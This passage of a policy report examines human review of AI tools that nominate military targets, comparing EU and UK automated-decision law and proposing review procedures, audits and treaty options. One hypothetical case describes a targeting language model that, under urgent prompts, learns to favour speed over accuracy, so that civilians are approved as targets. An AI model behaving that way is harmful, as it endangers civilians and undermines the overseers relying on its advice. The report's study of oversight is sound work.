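The ICRC treats existing law as the starting point and says states may need to reinforce it with new legal instruments, operational guidance or policies. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until new international rules are in place.

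The main weakness of the existing duty is that outsiders can seldom test an army's claim that a longer check was not feasible. They would need to know the tool's error rate, how long each reviewer had and why the strike could not wait. The Protocol does not require an army to publish any of this.

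## What civilian law on automated decisions requires of human review

The law of war requires attackers to verify targets but does not specify what a person must do to review a machine's output. European data protection law is more specific, because banks, employers and public authorities also score people with software and then ask an employee to approve the result. These rules don't bind an army choosing targets, but they are a useful comparison because regulators and courts have had to decide when such an approval counts as real human review.

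### Article 22 and token approval

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

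Under guidance that EU data protection regulators revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone merely click "approve". If an employee routinely applies a machine's profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

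The last of these conditions is the hardest to meet in targeting. B., the officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's nominations, had some authority, since he could reject a name if the voice was a woman's. But by his account he looked at almost none of the data. The reviewer in Samir's case would also fail to meet this condition if the screen left out the word "pipes", however long the review took.

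### When the score is the decision

A harder case arises when one organization produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

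The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even though the bank is the one that formally refuses the loan.

The judges were concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacks the information to do so. The ruling did not establish that SCHUFA had broken the law. The German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case and whether an exception applied, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains.

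Armies can have a similar gap. An officer who approves a name may not know how the program calculated its score, while the unit that built the program can say that the officer made the decision. A commander can order that unit to explain the calculation, but a bank cannot order a credit agency to do so. Getting an explanation is harder for the commander when the program belongs to a private supplier.

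In 2025 the CJEU clarified what people can demand to know about automated decisions. The case, summarized in the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which of her personal data the assessment had used, and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help.

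The Austrian court that referred the case had seen clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false, because it showed very good credit standing for someone the company had rated as a bad risk. An explanation therefore has limited value unless someone can check it against the records.

Dun & Bradstreet also invoked trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company must give the regulator or a court any information it considers protected, and that body then decides how much the customer may see.

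### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of the tools, whereas Article 22 concerns decisions. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" when a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. The Act thus treats decision support, which the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out, as a setting in which human control can fail.

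Article 14 is more about what people are able to do than what they actually do. It sets no minimum review time, no limit on the number of cases per reviewer and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A tool with a clear display and an override button could comply even if its users were too busy to use the button.

The requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match and allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

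However, EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A private company could therefore need two people to confirm a match while the police need only one, even though the police can arrest the person.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by the legal blog Verfassungsblog. Lawmakers reasoned that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* page. The GDPR doesn't cover national security either.

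Even for civilian uses, most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started, so nobody can yet measure how well they work in practice. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the duties were due to apply. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

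### Changes to the rules in the EU and UK

The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 itself. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of EU governments' first compromise text dropped the change, which suggests they had similar doubts. They were discussing a second compromise text in April 2026, according to a note by the Council of the EU.

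On 5 February 2026, Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow automated decisions if safeguards are in place. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". But Parliament also wrote the test for token approval into the law, so a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

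The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on this phrase in March 2026. Besides authority and training, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) includes three conditions that bear directly on target lists:

- A person must review every decision, so spot checks are not enough.
- The review must happen before the decision takes effect, while the person can still change it.
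- Designing or building the system does not count as involvement in its decisions.

By this standard, the Israeli army's reported check of several hundred Lavender nominations would not count as human involvement in the decision about anyone outside the sample. Choosing the program's threshold probably wouldn't count either, because the ICO reasons that design happens long before anyone decides about a real person. This standard is stricter than Wood's view that people can control a weapon through limits they set in advance.

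Ministers could still weaken the British test, because the law enforcement rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018* allow them, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

### Whether reviewers do what the law expects

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that employers using software to score job applicants were making solely automated decisions. Most of these employers regarded the software as decision support, because a manager looked at the scores and selected candidates. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every score but concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the software had decided the red cases, even though a person clicked "reject".

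A unit could likewise review some targets properly and rubber-stamp others on the same list. But unlike a job applicant, who loses out because of a low score, a person in a war zone is in danger because of a high one. A targeting officer who studies the doubtful names and approves the highest-scoring ones without checking them would give the least protection to the people most likely to be attacked.

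The ICO's findings show that a written duty to review does not guarantee a review, but not how many rejections were wrong or how many a careful manager would have reversed. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight they require, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Green proposed that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

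The bail experiment described earlier supports part of Green's argument, because even a trained judge with full authority and the case file was not significantly more accurate with the algorithm's advice than without it. The experiment doesn't show that the judge failed to catch the algorithm's errors.

Regulators also lack an agreed way to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. An army that copied the wording of Article 14 would have the same problem. It could at least plant known errors among the target nominations and report how many its reviewers caught.

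### Applying the SCHUFA test to a nomination

Suppose a program gives Samir a score of 91 and an officer approves him as a target. Under the CJEU's reasoning, three questions determine whether the score was already the decision.

**Is the score a decision about a person?** The court's concept of a decision includes a probability calculated about someone, so Samir's score would qualify. The ICO's draft excludes software that only applies a simple rule set by a human, so a program that sends an alert when an approved target's phone enters a particular house might fall outside the test. A program that infers from phone records that Samir supplies rockets would fall within it.

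Software produced the judgement about Samir automatically if it combined his calls, contacts and movements into a score by itself. If an analyst read the intercept, concluded that he was a supplier and typed this into a database, a person made the judgement, even if software later displayed it.

The score seriously affects Samir if the officer relies strongly on it, because a place on a strike list is certainly serious. The approval rate alone cannot show whether the officer does, but an investigator could test this by planting ten nominations with high scores and transcripts that are plainly about plumbing. The officer probably relies strongly on the score if they reject only one of the ten, but not if they reject nine.

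Lavender's scores would probably meet the test for many suspected junior militants if the officers' accounts are accurate, but not if analysts examined every nomination independently, as the Israeli military says they did.

If the answer is yes, the people who built the program and chose its threshold would share responsibility for the decision about the man's status, and could not describe their work as only preparation. The program would still not be an autonomous weapon on that account.

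### Where the comparison breaks down

In civilian law, the person affected is an important check on errors. A loan applicant can point out that a debt belongs to someone with the same name. Samir may be the only person who knows enough to correct his file, but an army can't warn him that he is on a list and ask him to explain the pipes, because a real supplier would flee.

Secrecy is a lesser obstacle. The CJEU dealt with trade secrets by having them shown to a regulator or court, and a state could similarly let judges or inspectors with security clearance examine targeting records. The British law enforcement rules take another approach, allowing police and similar authorities to withhold notice of an automated decision and the chance to contest it if national security requires this. The authorities must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human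 involvement. But this reconsideration comes after the decision, so it cannot undo a bombing the way it can unfreeze a bank account.

Civilian review standards may be impossible to meet for some military targets, because a missile launcher may fire within minutes, while a bank can usually wait a day before deciding on a loan. But when an attack can wait, there is reason to require more careful review than for a loan, because death is irreversible.

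The civilian rules also protect people from decisions based on their personal data, but Gospel mostly nominates buildings, and the label on the school in Minab described a place. The pupils were not on any list, so a rule modelled on Article 22 would not have protected them. Fighters have no right under the law of war to individual human consideration like a loan applicant's, because an army may generally attack them at any time while they are fighters.

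| Civilian requirement | What it could mean for target nominations |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have authority, competence and all relevant data | Applies almost unchanged, and could cover buildings as well as people |
| A person reviews every case before the decision takes effect | Applies to planned strikes; urgent ones allow only the checks that fit the time |
| Whoever produces a decisive score must account for it | Applies to intelligence units and private suppliers |
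| The person affected receives an explanation | Unworkable before a strike; an independent body could receive it instead |
| The person affected can contest the decision | No real equivalent before a strike |
| A person reconsiders a secret decision afterwards | Can remove survivors from a list, but must come before an attack to prevent a death |

Investigators could still borrow the civilian requirements that make sense for military use, even though EU lawmakers prefer international law in military matters. When assessing whether an army took feasible precautions, they could ask whether its reviewers had the training to understand the tool, the authority to reject its recommendations and access to the original evidence. This would not require a new treaty, but someone outside the chain of command would need access to the answers.

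## Procedures for approving machine-nominated targets

A reviewer can have the training, authority and evidence needed to check a nomination and still approve it out of habit. A targeting cell, the team that prepares and approves targets, can add steps that make this less likely. Most of the evidence for such steps comes from medicine, airports and online experiments. Commanders in a hurry can also weaken any of these steps.

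### Judging the evidence before seeing the score

To reduce anchoring, the software can hide Samir's score and the label "rocket supplier" until the reviewer has read the transcript and written down how likely Samir is to be a supplier. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a version that requires an alternative hypothesis before a doctor accepts a diagnosis.

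*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, was an early test with AI advice. It asked 199 people online to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while in others they first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

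| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped people resist bad advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI's advice was bad. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that participants also used good advice slightly less. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

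However, in a later study with 373 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. That task resembles targeting more than choosing ingredients does, because it also requires judging how dangerous someone is. The steps were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work, and Buçinca and colleagues found a similar pattern.

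Even with the score hidden, the reviewer knows that the machine nominated Samir, which is a clue to its assessment. A cell could conceal this by mixing in files that the machine did not nominate. Adding one such file for every four nominations would give reviewers 25% more to read. Writing down a first judgement adds only a minute or two, but a rushed reviewer can make the step useless by typing "90%" every time.

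### An independent second source

A rule that every target needs evidence the tool has not used is meant to guard against copied and outdated information. The new evidence could be surveillance of the workshop in Samir's case, while a recent satellite image might be enough for a building.

The evidence for this step comes more from cases such as the Minab school strike than from trials. The step can take a few minutes if an image already exists, or up to a week if it requires surveillance.

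How easily a reviewer can check the evidence also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reviewer is more likely to read the transcript if it opens with one click than if another unit has to send it.

Commanders can defeat the rule by requiring less evidence, as Israel's army reportedly did for Lavender nominations early in the war in Gaza.

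### Two-person approval

A second reviewer can catch a mistake that the first made through tiredness or a misreading. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of false nominations. Two such reviewers who work separately and make independent errors would catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the total falls to 68%.

Requiring a second signature also doubles the reviewing work. If the army doesn't add staff, each reviewer has half as long per file. If each reviewer then caught only 35% of errors instead of 60%, the pair would catch about 58%, slightly less than one reviewer with the original amount of time.

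The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first answer, and the cell should send disagreements to someone else. A captain who learns that a colonel has already approved the target may still defer to rank. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which, for part of the study, a nurse working with the researchers used a script to challenge clinicians' decisions about unsafe AI advice. An army could similarly test whether people listen to objections by planting a sceptical colleague in an exercise and varying the colleague's rank.

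### Minimum times and caps

A minimum review time or a cap on targets per reviewer limits how much superiors can rush reviewers. Human Rights Watch supports the principle in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), asking that the speed and scale of military AI stay within users' cognitive capacities.

A timer is easy to install, but a reviewer can open a file and look away until the time is up. Extra minutes don't guarantee attention, since *Meaningful Human Command* links boredom and low engagement to mind wandering. A cap on approvals per shift works better against haste because a reviewer can't approve more targets by finishing early. If files take 30 minutes each and a reviewer spends six hours of a shift on them, the cap would be 12.

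Both limits need an exception for urgent targets. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who must judge AI recommendations "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". It adds that Australia's March 2026 defence AI policy sets out principles but does not yet define the operational standard. A cell under pressure could label ordinary targets as urgent, so it would need to record why each urgent target could not wait. If urgent cases rose from 5% of approvals to 50% in a month, an inspector would have good reason to ask whether the enemy's behaviour had changed or the cell was labelling ordinary targets as urgent.

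### A record of sources and reasons

Without a record, nobody can later tell whether the transcript was missing or mistranslated, or whether the reviewer never opened it. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, suggests that design standards could require tools to log every input and output, much as an airliner's black box records a flight. Logging takes none of the reviewer's time.

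Writing the reasons takes the reviewer longer, perhaps three minutes. A useful form would require the reviewer to state what supports the nomination, what else could explain the evidence, and what they did to find out. An entry such as "Caller may mean plumbing pipes; asked for surveillance" would cover the last two points, which "High score, two sources" would leave out.

Under pressure, reviewers copy the same reason from file to file. Software can easily find identical entries, but it is harder to detect when reviewers have used a language model to write a different plausible reason for each file. The targeting cell could ban reviewers from using language models to write their reasons, or ask them to explain a few of their decisions aloud.

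### Planted false nominations

People often overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in artificial luggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport screening systems counter this problem with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners whether they noticed. The experiment explains why planted images might help, but it doesn't prove that they make screeners better at finding real bombs.

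An accurate tool makes few false nominations. In a list of 1,000 names with 20 false ones, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of false nominations from 2% to about 11%, but reviewers must check 10% more files. The planted files also give reviewers feedback they would seldom get from a real strike.

Planting fake files in a targeting cell is riskier than planting test images at an airport, where a miss is harmless, because a file approved by mistake could send a bomb to a real address. Planted files should therefore describe invented people at coordinates that the weapons software is set to refuse, and a test officer should remove any that a reviewer approves. Some armies might reasonably use the method only in exercises.

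A unit that tests its target reviewers by planting errors in the files can make the test too easy by choosing obvious ones, such as a woman on a list of suspected fighters from an all-male force. The test is more informative if outsiders write the files and base the errors on mistakes that earlier strikes revealed.

### Sampled audits

Some errors get past every reviewer, particularly when the reviewers all rely on the same database. To look for these errors, a separate team audits a random sample of approved and rejected nominations, investigating them more thoroughly than the cell can, before the strike where possible. For a cell that handles 100 nominations a day, auditing one in 20 at four hours each would take 20 staff hours a day.

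Kwik uses a hypothetical case to show why units have to share their results. Autonomous drones mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern in the region's traditional clothing. Each platoon sees one or two errors and dismisses them as accidents. If the platoons shared their reports, commanders would see that the same group of people keeps dying, and they could act even without knowing that the pattern was the cause.

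Existing practice falls well short of this. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan that found US after-action assessments were often slow, short of resources and focused on whether the strike had achieved its military aim. Audits are also easy to cut in a busy week because they produce no targets. Placing the auditors under a different commander would make it harder to reassign them.

### A rule for suspending the tool

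The ICRC wants armed forces to have a process for suspending a tool when problems with its reliability, safety or legal compliance appear, and for modifying, retesting and reviewing it before using it again. If they decide in advance how many errors justify suspension, commanders do not have to make that judgment in the middle of an offensive.

Suppose the cell must stop if an audit of 50 approved nominations finds three or more false ones. If 2% of all approvals are false, about 8% of audits would stop the cell unnecessarily. If 10% are false, about 89% of audits would stop it.

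The next step depends on how well people understand the fault. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers under pressure write urgent questions to a language model that advises on targets. The model learns to favour speed over accuracy, and after a month an outside report reveals that many approved targets were civilian. Engineers could tell officers to avoid words such as "faster", but Kwik thinks it more prudent to withdraw the tool and test it extensively, because a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation.

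Suspension is the most disruptive safeguard because the army loses the whole tool. A commander who depends on it will be tempted to dispute the audit or raise the threshold for suspension. Regular practice without the tool would make stopping less disruptive, and someone who is not responsible for the number of strikes could decide when to restart it.

### Writing the steps into orders

Rules of engagement are directives that tell armed forces when, where and how they may use force. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner argues that these rules suit military AI because they are specific to a mission and commanders can change them as events develop. The rules can limit the areas and tasks for which staff use a tool, set time checks, and specify when an operator must consult a superior or a lawyer.

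Many armed forces choose their rules of engagement from a numbered catalogue. At a workshop in The Hague in November 2024, legal, military and technical experts examined whether this format could be used for instructions about AI. Kwik and colleagues report in the Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025) that the experts agreed rules of engagement remain foundational, but that AI may also need flexible directives written for a particular context. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, similarly expects some rules may eventually have to be specific to a weapon instead of its operator.

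For the district where Samir lives, an invented directive might contain these orders:

- Staff may use the tool to nominate people only for planned strikes.
- No reviewer may approve more than 12 targets in a shift.
- Every approval requires evidence that the tool has not used.
- Only the theatre commander may waive these rules, in writing and for no more than 24 hours.

A state can issue such orders without waiting for a treaty, and a junior officer can cite them when a superior asks for more targets. But commanders can relax an order as quickly as they can issue one. Israel's leadership raised its limit on civilian deaths within hours of the attack on 7 October 2023. A written waiver with an expiry date at least records who approved the change and when, and the commander has to renew it to keep it in force.

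### Interfaces and training

These procedures need software that supports them. Boardman and McNeish build on a NATO research group's work and list six dimensions of human control in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. People need a choice of actions, the ability to change what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour.

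The NATO group turned these dimensions into sample requirements for engineers. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and make informed decisions. The brackets mark a value that each project has to fill in and test, usually with real users. Without a specific value, whatever time the schedule allows could count as sufficient. A targeting tool might pass if trained reviewers who have 30 minutes per file catch at least 80 of 100 planted errors.

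The ICRC recommends that screens avoid overwhelming users, let them challenge an output, and show how current each set of data is and how much weight the tool gave it. Samir's screen would then show the word "pipes" and the date of the call. Letting officers customize a tool may be less wise. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on countering anchoring, cites an experiment in which people who believed they had customized a recommendation system followed it more often, whether or not it was accurate.

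User satisfaction is also a poor guide. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If an army chose the screen its officers preferred, it might choose the one on which officers miss more errors.

The ICRC wants users to be trained in how a tool produces its outputs, how an enemy could deceive it and how automation bias affects them, with regular exercises in realistic settings. This training seems necessary for any of the steps above to work. It may not do much alone, because the ophthalmology study also notes methodological problems in research on whether teaching clinical reasoning reduces bias.

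### One nomination from start to finish

The sequence below combines the strongest steps for a planned strike on a person. The times are illustrative, and an army would have to measure its own.

| Step | What staff do | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | A reviewer reads the original sources with the score hidden, then writes a probability and another possible explanation | 15 |
| Comparison | The reviewer sees the score and its main inputs, and records any change of mind | 5 |
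| Source check | The reviewer traces each report to its origin and requests evidence the tool has not used | 10 |
| New evidence | An analyst examines the new images, surveillance or informant's report | 30 |
| Second review | Another reviewer judges the full file without seeing the score or the first answer | 25 |
| Decision | A lawyer and a commander consider the person's legal status, precautions and civilian harm | 30 |
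| Final check | The operator confirms the person and place, and looks for civilians, just before the attack | 5 |

The total is 120 minutes of staff time per nomination. Planting one false file for every ten real ones adds about three minutes, and a four-hour audit of one nomination in 20 adds another 12, which brings the total to about 135 minutes.

Samir's file would not get that far at first. The reviewer reads about the pipes, writes "20%, may be a plumber", and only then sees the score of 91. The source check shows that both reports come from one call, and that call alone makes it about 9% likely that he supplies rocket crews. After 30 minutes, the reviewer either closes the file or asks for surveillance. A second reviewer gets involved only if the new evidence is strong enough.

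For a missile launcher that may fire within ten minutes, the cell needs a shorter procedure. One observer who does not know the software's label describes the vehicle from live video while a colleague checks the map of protected sites. The commander then decides. This might take three minutes. Auditors would later examine every use of the shorter procedure, not just a sample.

The full sequence is slow for a single target, but a large force could staff it. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in the Iran campaign. At two and a quarter staff hours per target, the sequence would take 765 staff hours a day, or about 77 people working ten-hour shifts. If another 340 nominations a day stopped after the first 30 minutes, the cell would need about 94 people. The American cell for urgent targets in 2003 had more than 2,000 people.

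Collecting new evidence is harder to scale than reviewing existing files. Israel's "target factory" had enough staff to review the files of all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, but watching each of them for a week would have taken 37,000 weeks of surveillance. An army with a list that long would have to choose whom to investigate and leave the others unapproved.

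## Proposals for rules on AI in the targeting process

Some campaigners and researchers want rules that bind states, because commanders can relax their own orders on reviewing targets. No treaty deals specifically with software that recommends targets, and when Blanchard and Bruun surveyed the field in June 2025, they found no international forum dedicated to it. They wrote that states could add decision-support software to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach and rely on broader commitments about military AI. They think any of the three options can be justified, and that the choice will depend on what governments are willing to do.

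### Adding decision support to the autonomous weapons talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Diplomats there have spent more than a decade discussing how people work with automated weapons, and Blanchard and Bruun see an advantage in using that expertise. The talks have already covered audit trails and investigations of harmful incidents, both of which would be just as useful for a target list.

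They also see two drawbacks. First, delegates have avoided tying the talks to any one technology, so they could overlook problems specific to AI and lessons from regulating it in health care and policing. Second, decision support also includes software for supply chains and wargames, so delegates would have to choose a few tools or cover many superficially. This second problem is much smaller if states discuss only tools that nominate or rank targets.

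The need for consensus is a bigger obstacle, because any state can block a decision. Before a week-long conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law governs these weapons.

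Delegates agreed on a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and Stop Killer Robots calling it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, since the group may now draft an instrument but no state has agreed to be bound by it. The mandate concerns autonomous weapons, and adding AI tools that recommend targets would give reluctant states another reason to block the instrument.

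The need for consensus can shorten a text, as the expert group's report shows. On 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the final report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

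### What the experts' September text covers

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Under its working definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording is looser than that of earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. The earlier wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software might count as parts of a weapon system simply because they can feed data to one. States might then have to give them the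 legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

Suppose a program like Lavender sends names to an officer, who decides whether to order an air strike. The text does not cover the program and the aircraft, because they cannot attack anyone without that decision. If the same program sends coordinates to a drone that can attack without an operator, the program might count as a component of an autonomous weapon. That could be true even if the army requires someone to approve each attack, because the chair's recorded reading depends on what a system can do.

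The text therefore covers software that nominates targets only when it is used with a weapon that can attack by itself. It sets no standard for how the officer in the first case should review the names.

In a December 2025 draft, the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) told states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but only for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) urged states to negotiate the draft into a binding instrument. Automation bias can affect the people who launch or supervise autonomous weapons, and it matters at least as much for people who review target lists.

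Another change in September would matter if states reused the text for decision-support tools. The chair said it is hard to ensure that people understand something, so the revised wording would have states ensure only that it *can* be understood. A tool used on Samir's file could meet that test if a linguist in another unit could read the transcript and see that "pipes" was ambiguous, even if the reviewer never saw it.

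States could also borrow stricter rules that the experts left out. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Unlike a tank, a bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only while it is in military use, so there is a greater risk that a machine will attack it after it has become civilian again.

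If states applied the same limits to nomination tools, armies could still use software to find missile launchers but could not use Lavender to nominate people. This rule would be clearer than a requirement for "appropriate" review because it depends on the type of target. However, it might not have protected the school in Minab, because the military's records had an outdated label for it.

### A separate process and Article 36's call for a halt

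A separate process could be held in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, at the summits on responsible military AI, or in a new working group alongside the autonomous weapons talks. Blanchard and Bruun expect it could give more attention to mass data collection and human rights, which the weapons talks have largely neglected. PEACEMOMO and a German foundation co-organized a lunchtime side event at the expert group's September session that partly covered military AI beyond weapons, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

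A new forum would need time and money to agree on its scope and build expertise. It could also produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons, because one system can move between the two categories. If one agreement banned autonomous attacks on people while the other let software recommend them as targets for quick human approval, an army could add a brief approval step to escape the ban. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that separate forums share their work to avoid such conflicts.

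The campaign organization Article 36 has proposed what new rules should contain. In March 2026, Guyot and Moyes called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for recommending targets until international rules are in place. Their main demands for those rules are:

- AI-driven systems must not be the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.
- People must have the right to refuse the use of their personal data in these systems, and companies must protect that right.
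- The use of the systems must be traceable.
- States must disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause.

The halt would prohibit more than the rules that would replace it. Under the first demand, an army could eventually use a tool's output as one piece of evidence among several. During the halt, it could not base target recommendations on AI at all, even if the tool only finds enemy radars in an uninhabited area. A narrower halt, covering only tools that nominate people or buildings, would address the cases with the worst reported harm and give armies fewer reasons to reject it.

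The demand on personal data is the hardest to put into practice. A person in Gaza has no obvious way to tell the Israeli army to stop analysing their calls, and militants would also have reason to ask. The army might treat a refusal as suspicious. The right is easier to enforce against companies, which can refuse to supply data or storage, as Microsoft did when it cut off some services to Unit 8200. It could also endanger civilians, because armies use phone data to estimate how many people are in an area before a strike. A rule could allow that use but forbid using the same data to nominate people as targets.

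Guyot and Moyes acknowledge that some states expect these tools to protect civilians better. They reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that benefits in hypothetical cases should not outweigh harm in real wars. The officers' accounts of Lavender fit this pattern, although the IDF disputes them. For the United States, the numbers of targets are public but the time spent reviewing them is not, so the evidence supports the claim about more attacks but not the claim about little human evaluation. States that expect benefits could respond by publishing error rates and review times, but none of them has done so for a deployed targeting tool.

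A halt could also do harm if it removed a useful check, such as a program that warns staff about schools and hospitals. However, Article 36's wording applies to software that generates, identifies or recommends targets, so an army could presumably keep a program that only gives such warnings.

The states most opposed to new limits have spoken mainly about autonomous weapons. According to a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in November, Russia saw "big advantages" in these weapons for complying with the law of war. It found no convincing argument for more restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye said in September that the experts' references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards. States that resist limits on weapons that attack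 by themselves are unlikely to accept stricter limits on software whose recommendations a person approves.

### Relying on general commitments

Under the last option, governments would develop general principles for military AI and apply them to targeting tools and other military uses of AI. This would need no new negotiation about decision support. The table shows three such texts, none of them legally binding.

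| Text | Scope | Relevance to a reviewer of target nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, led by the United States (2023) | Military AI in general, so it includes decision support | States should train people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias |
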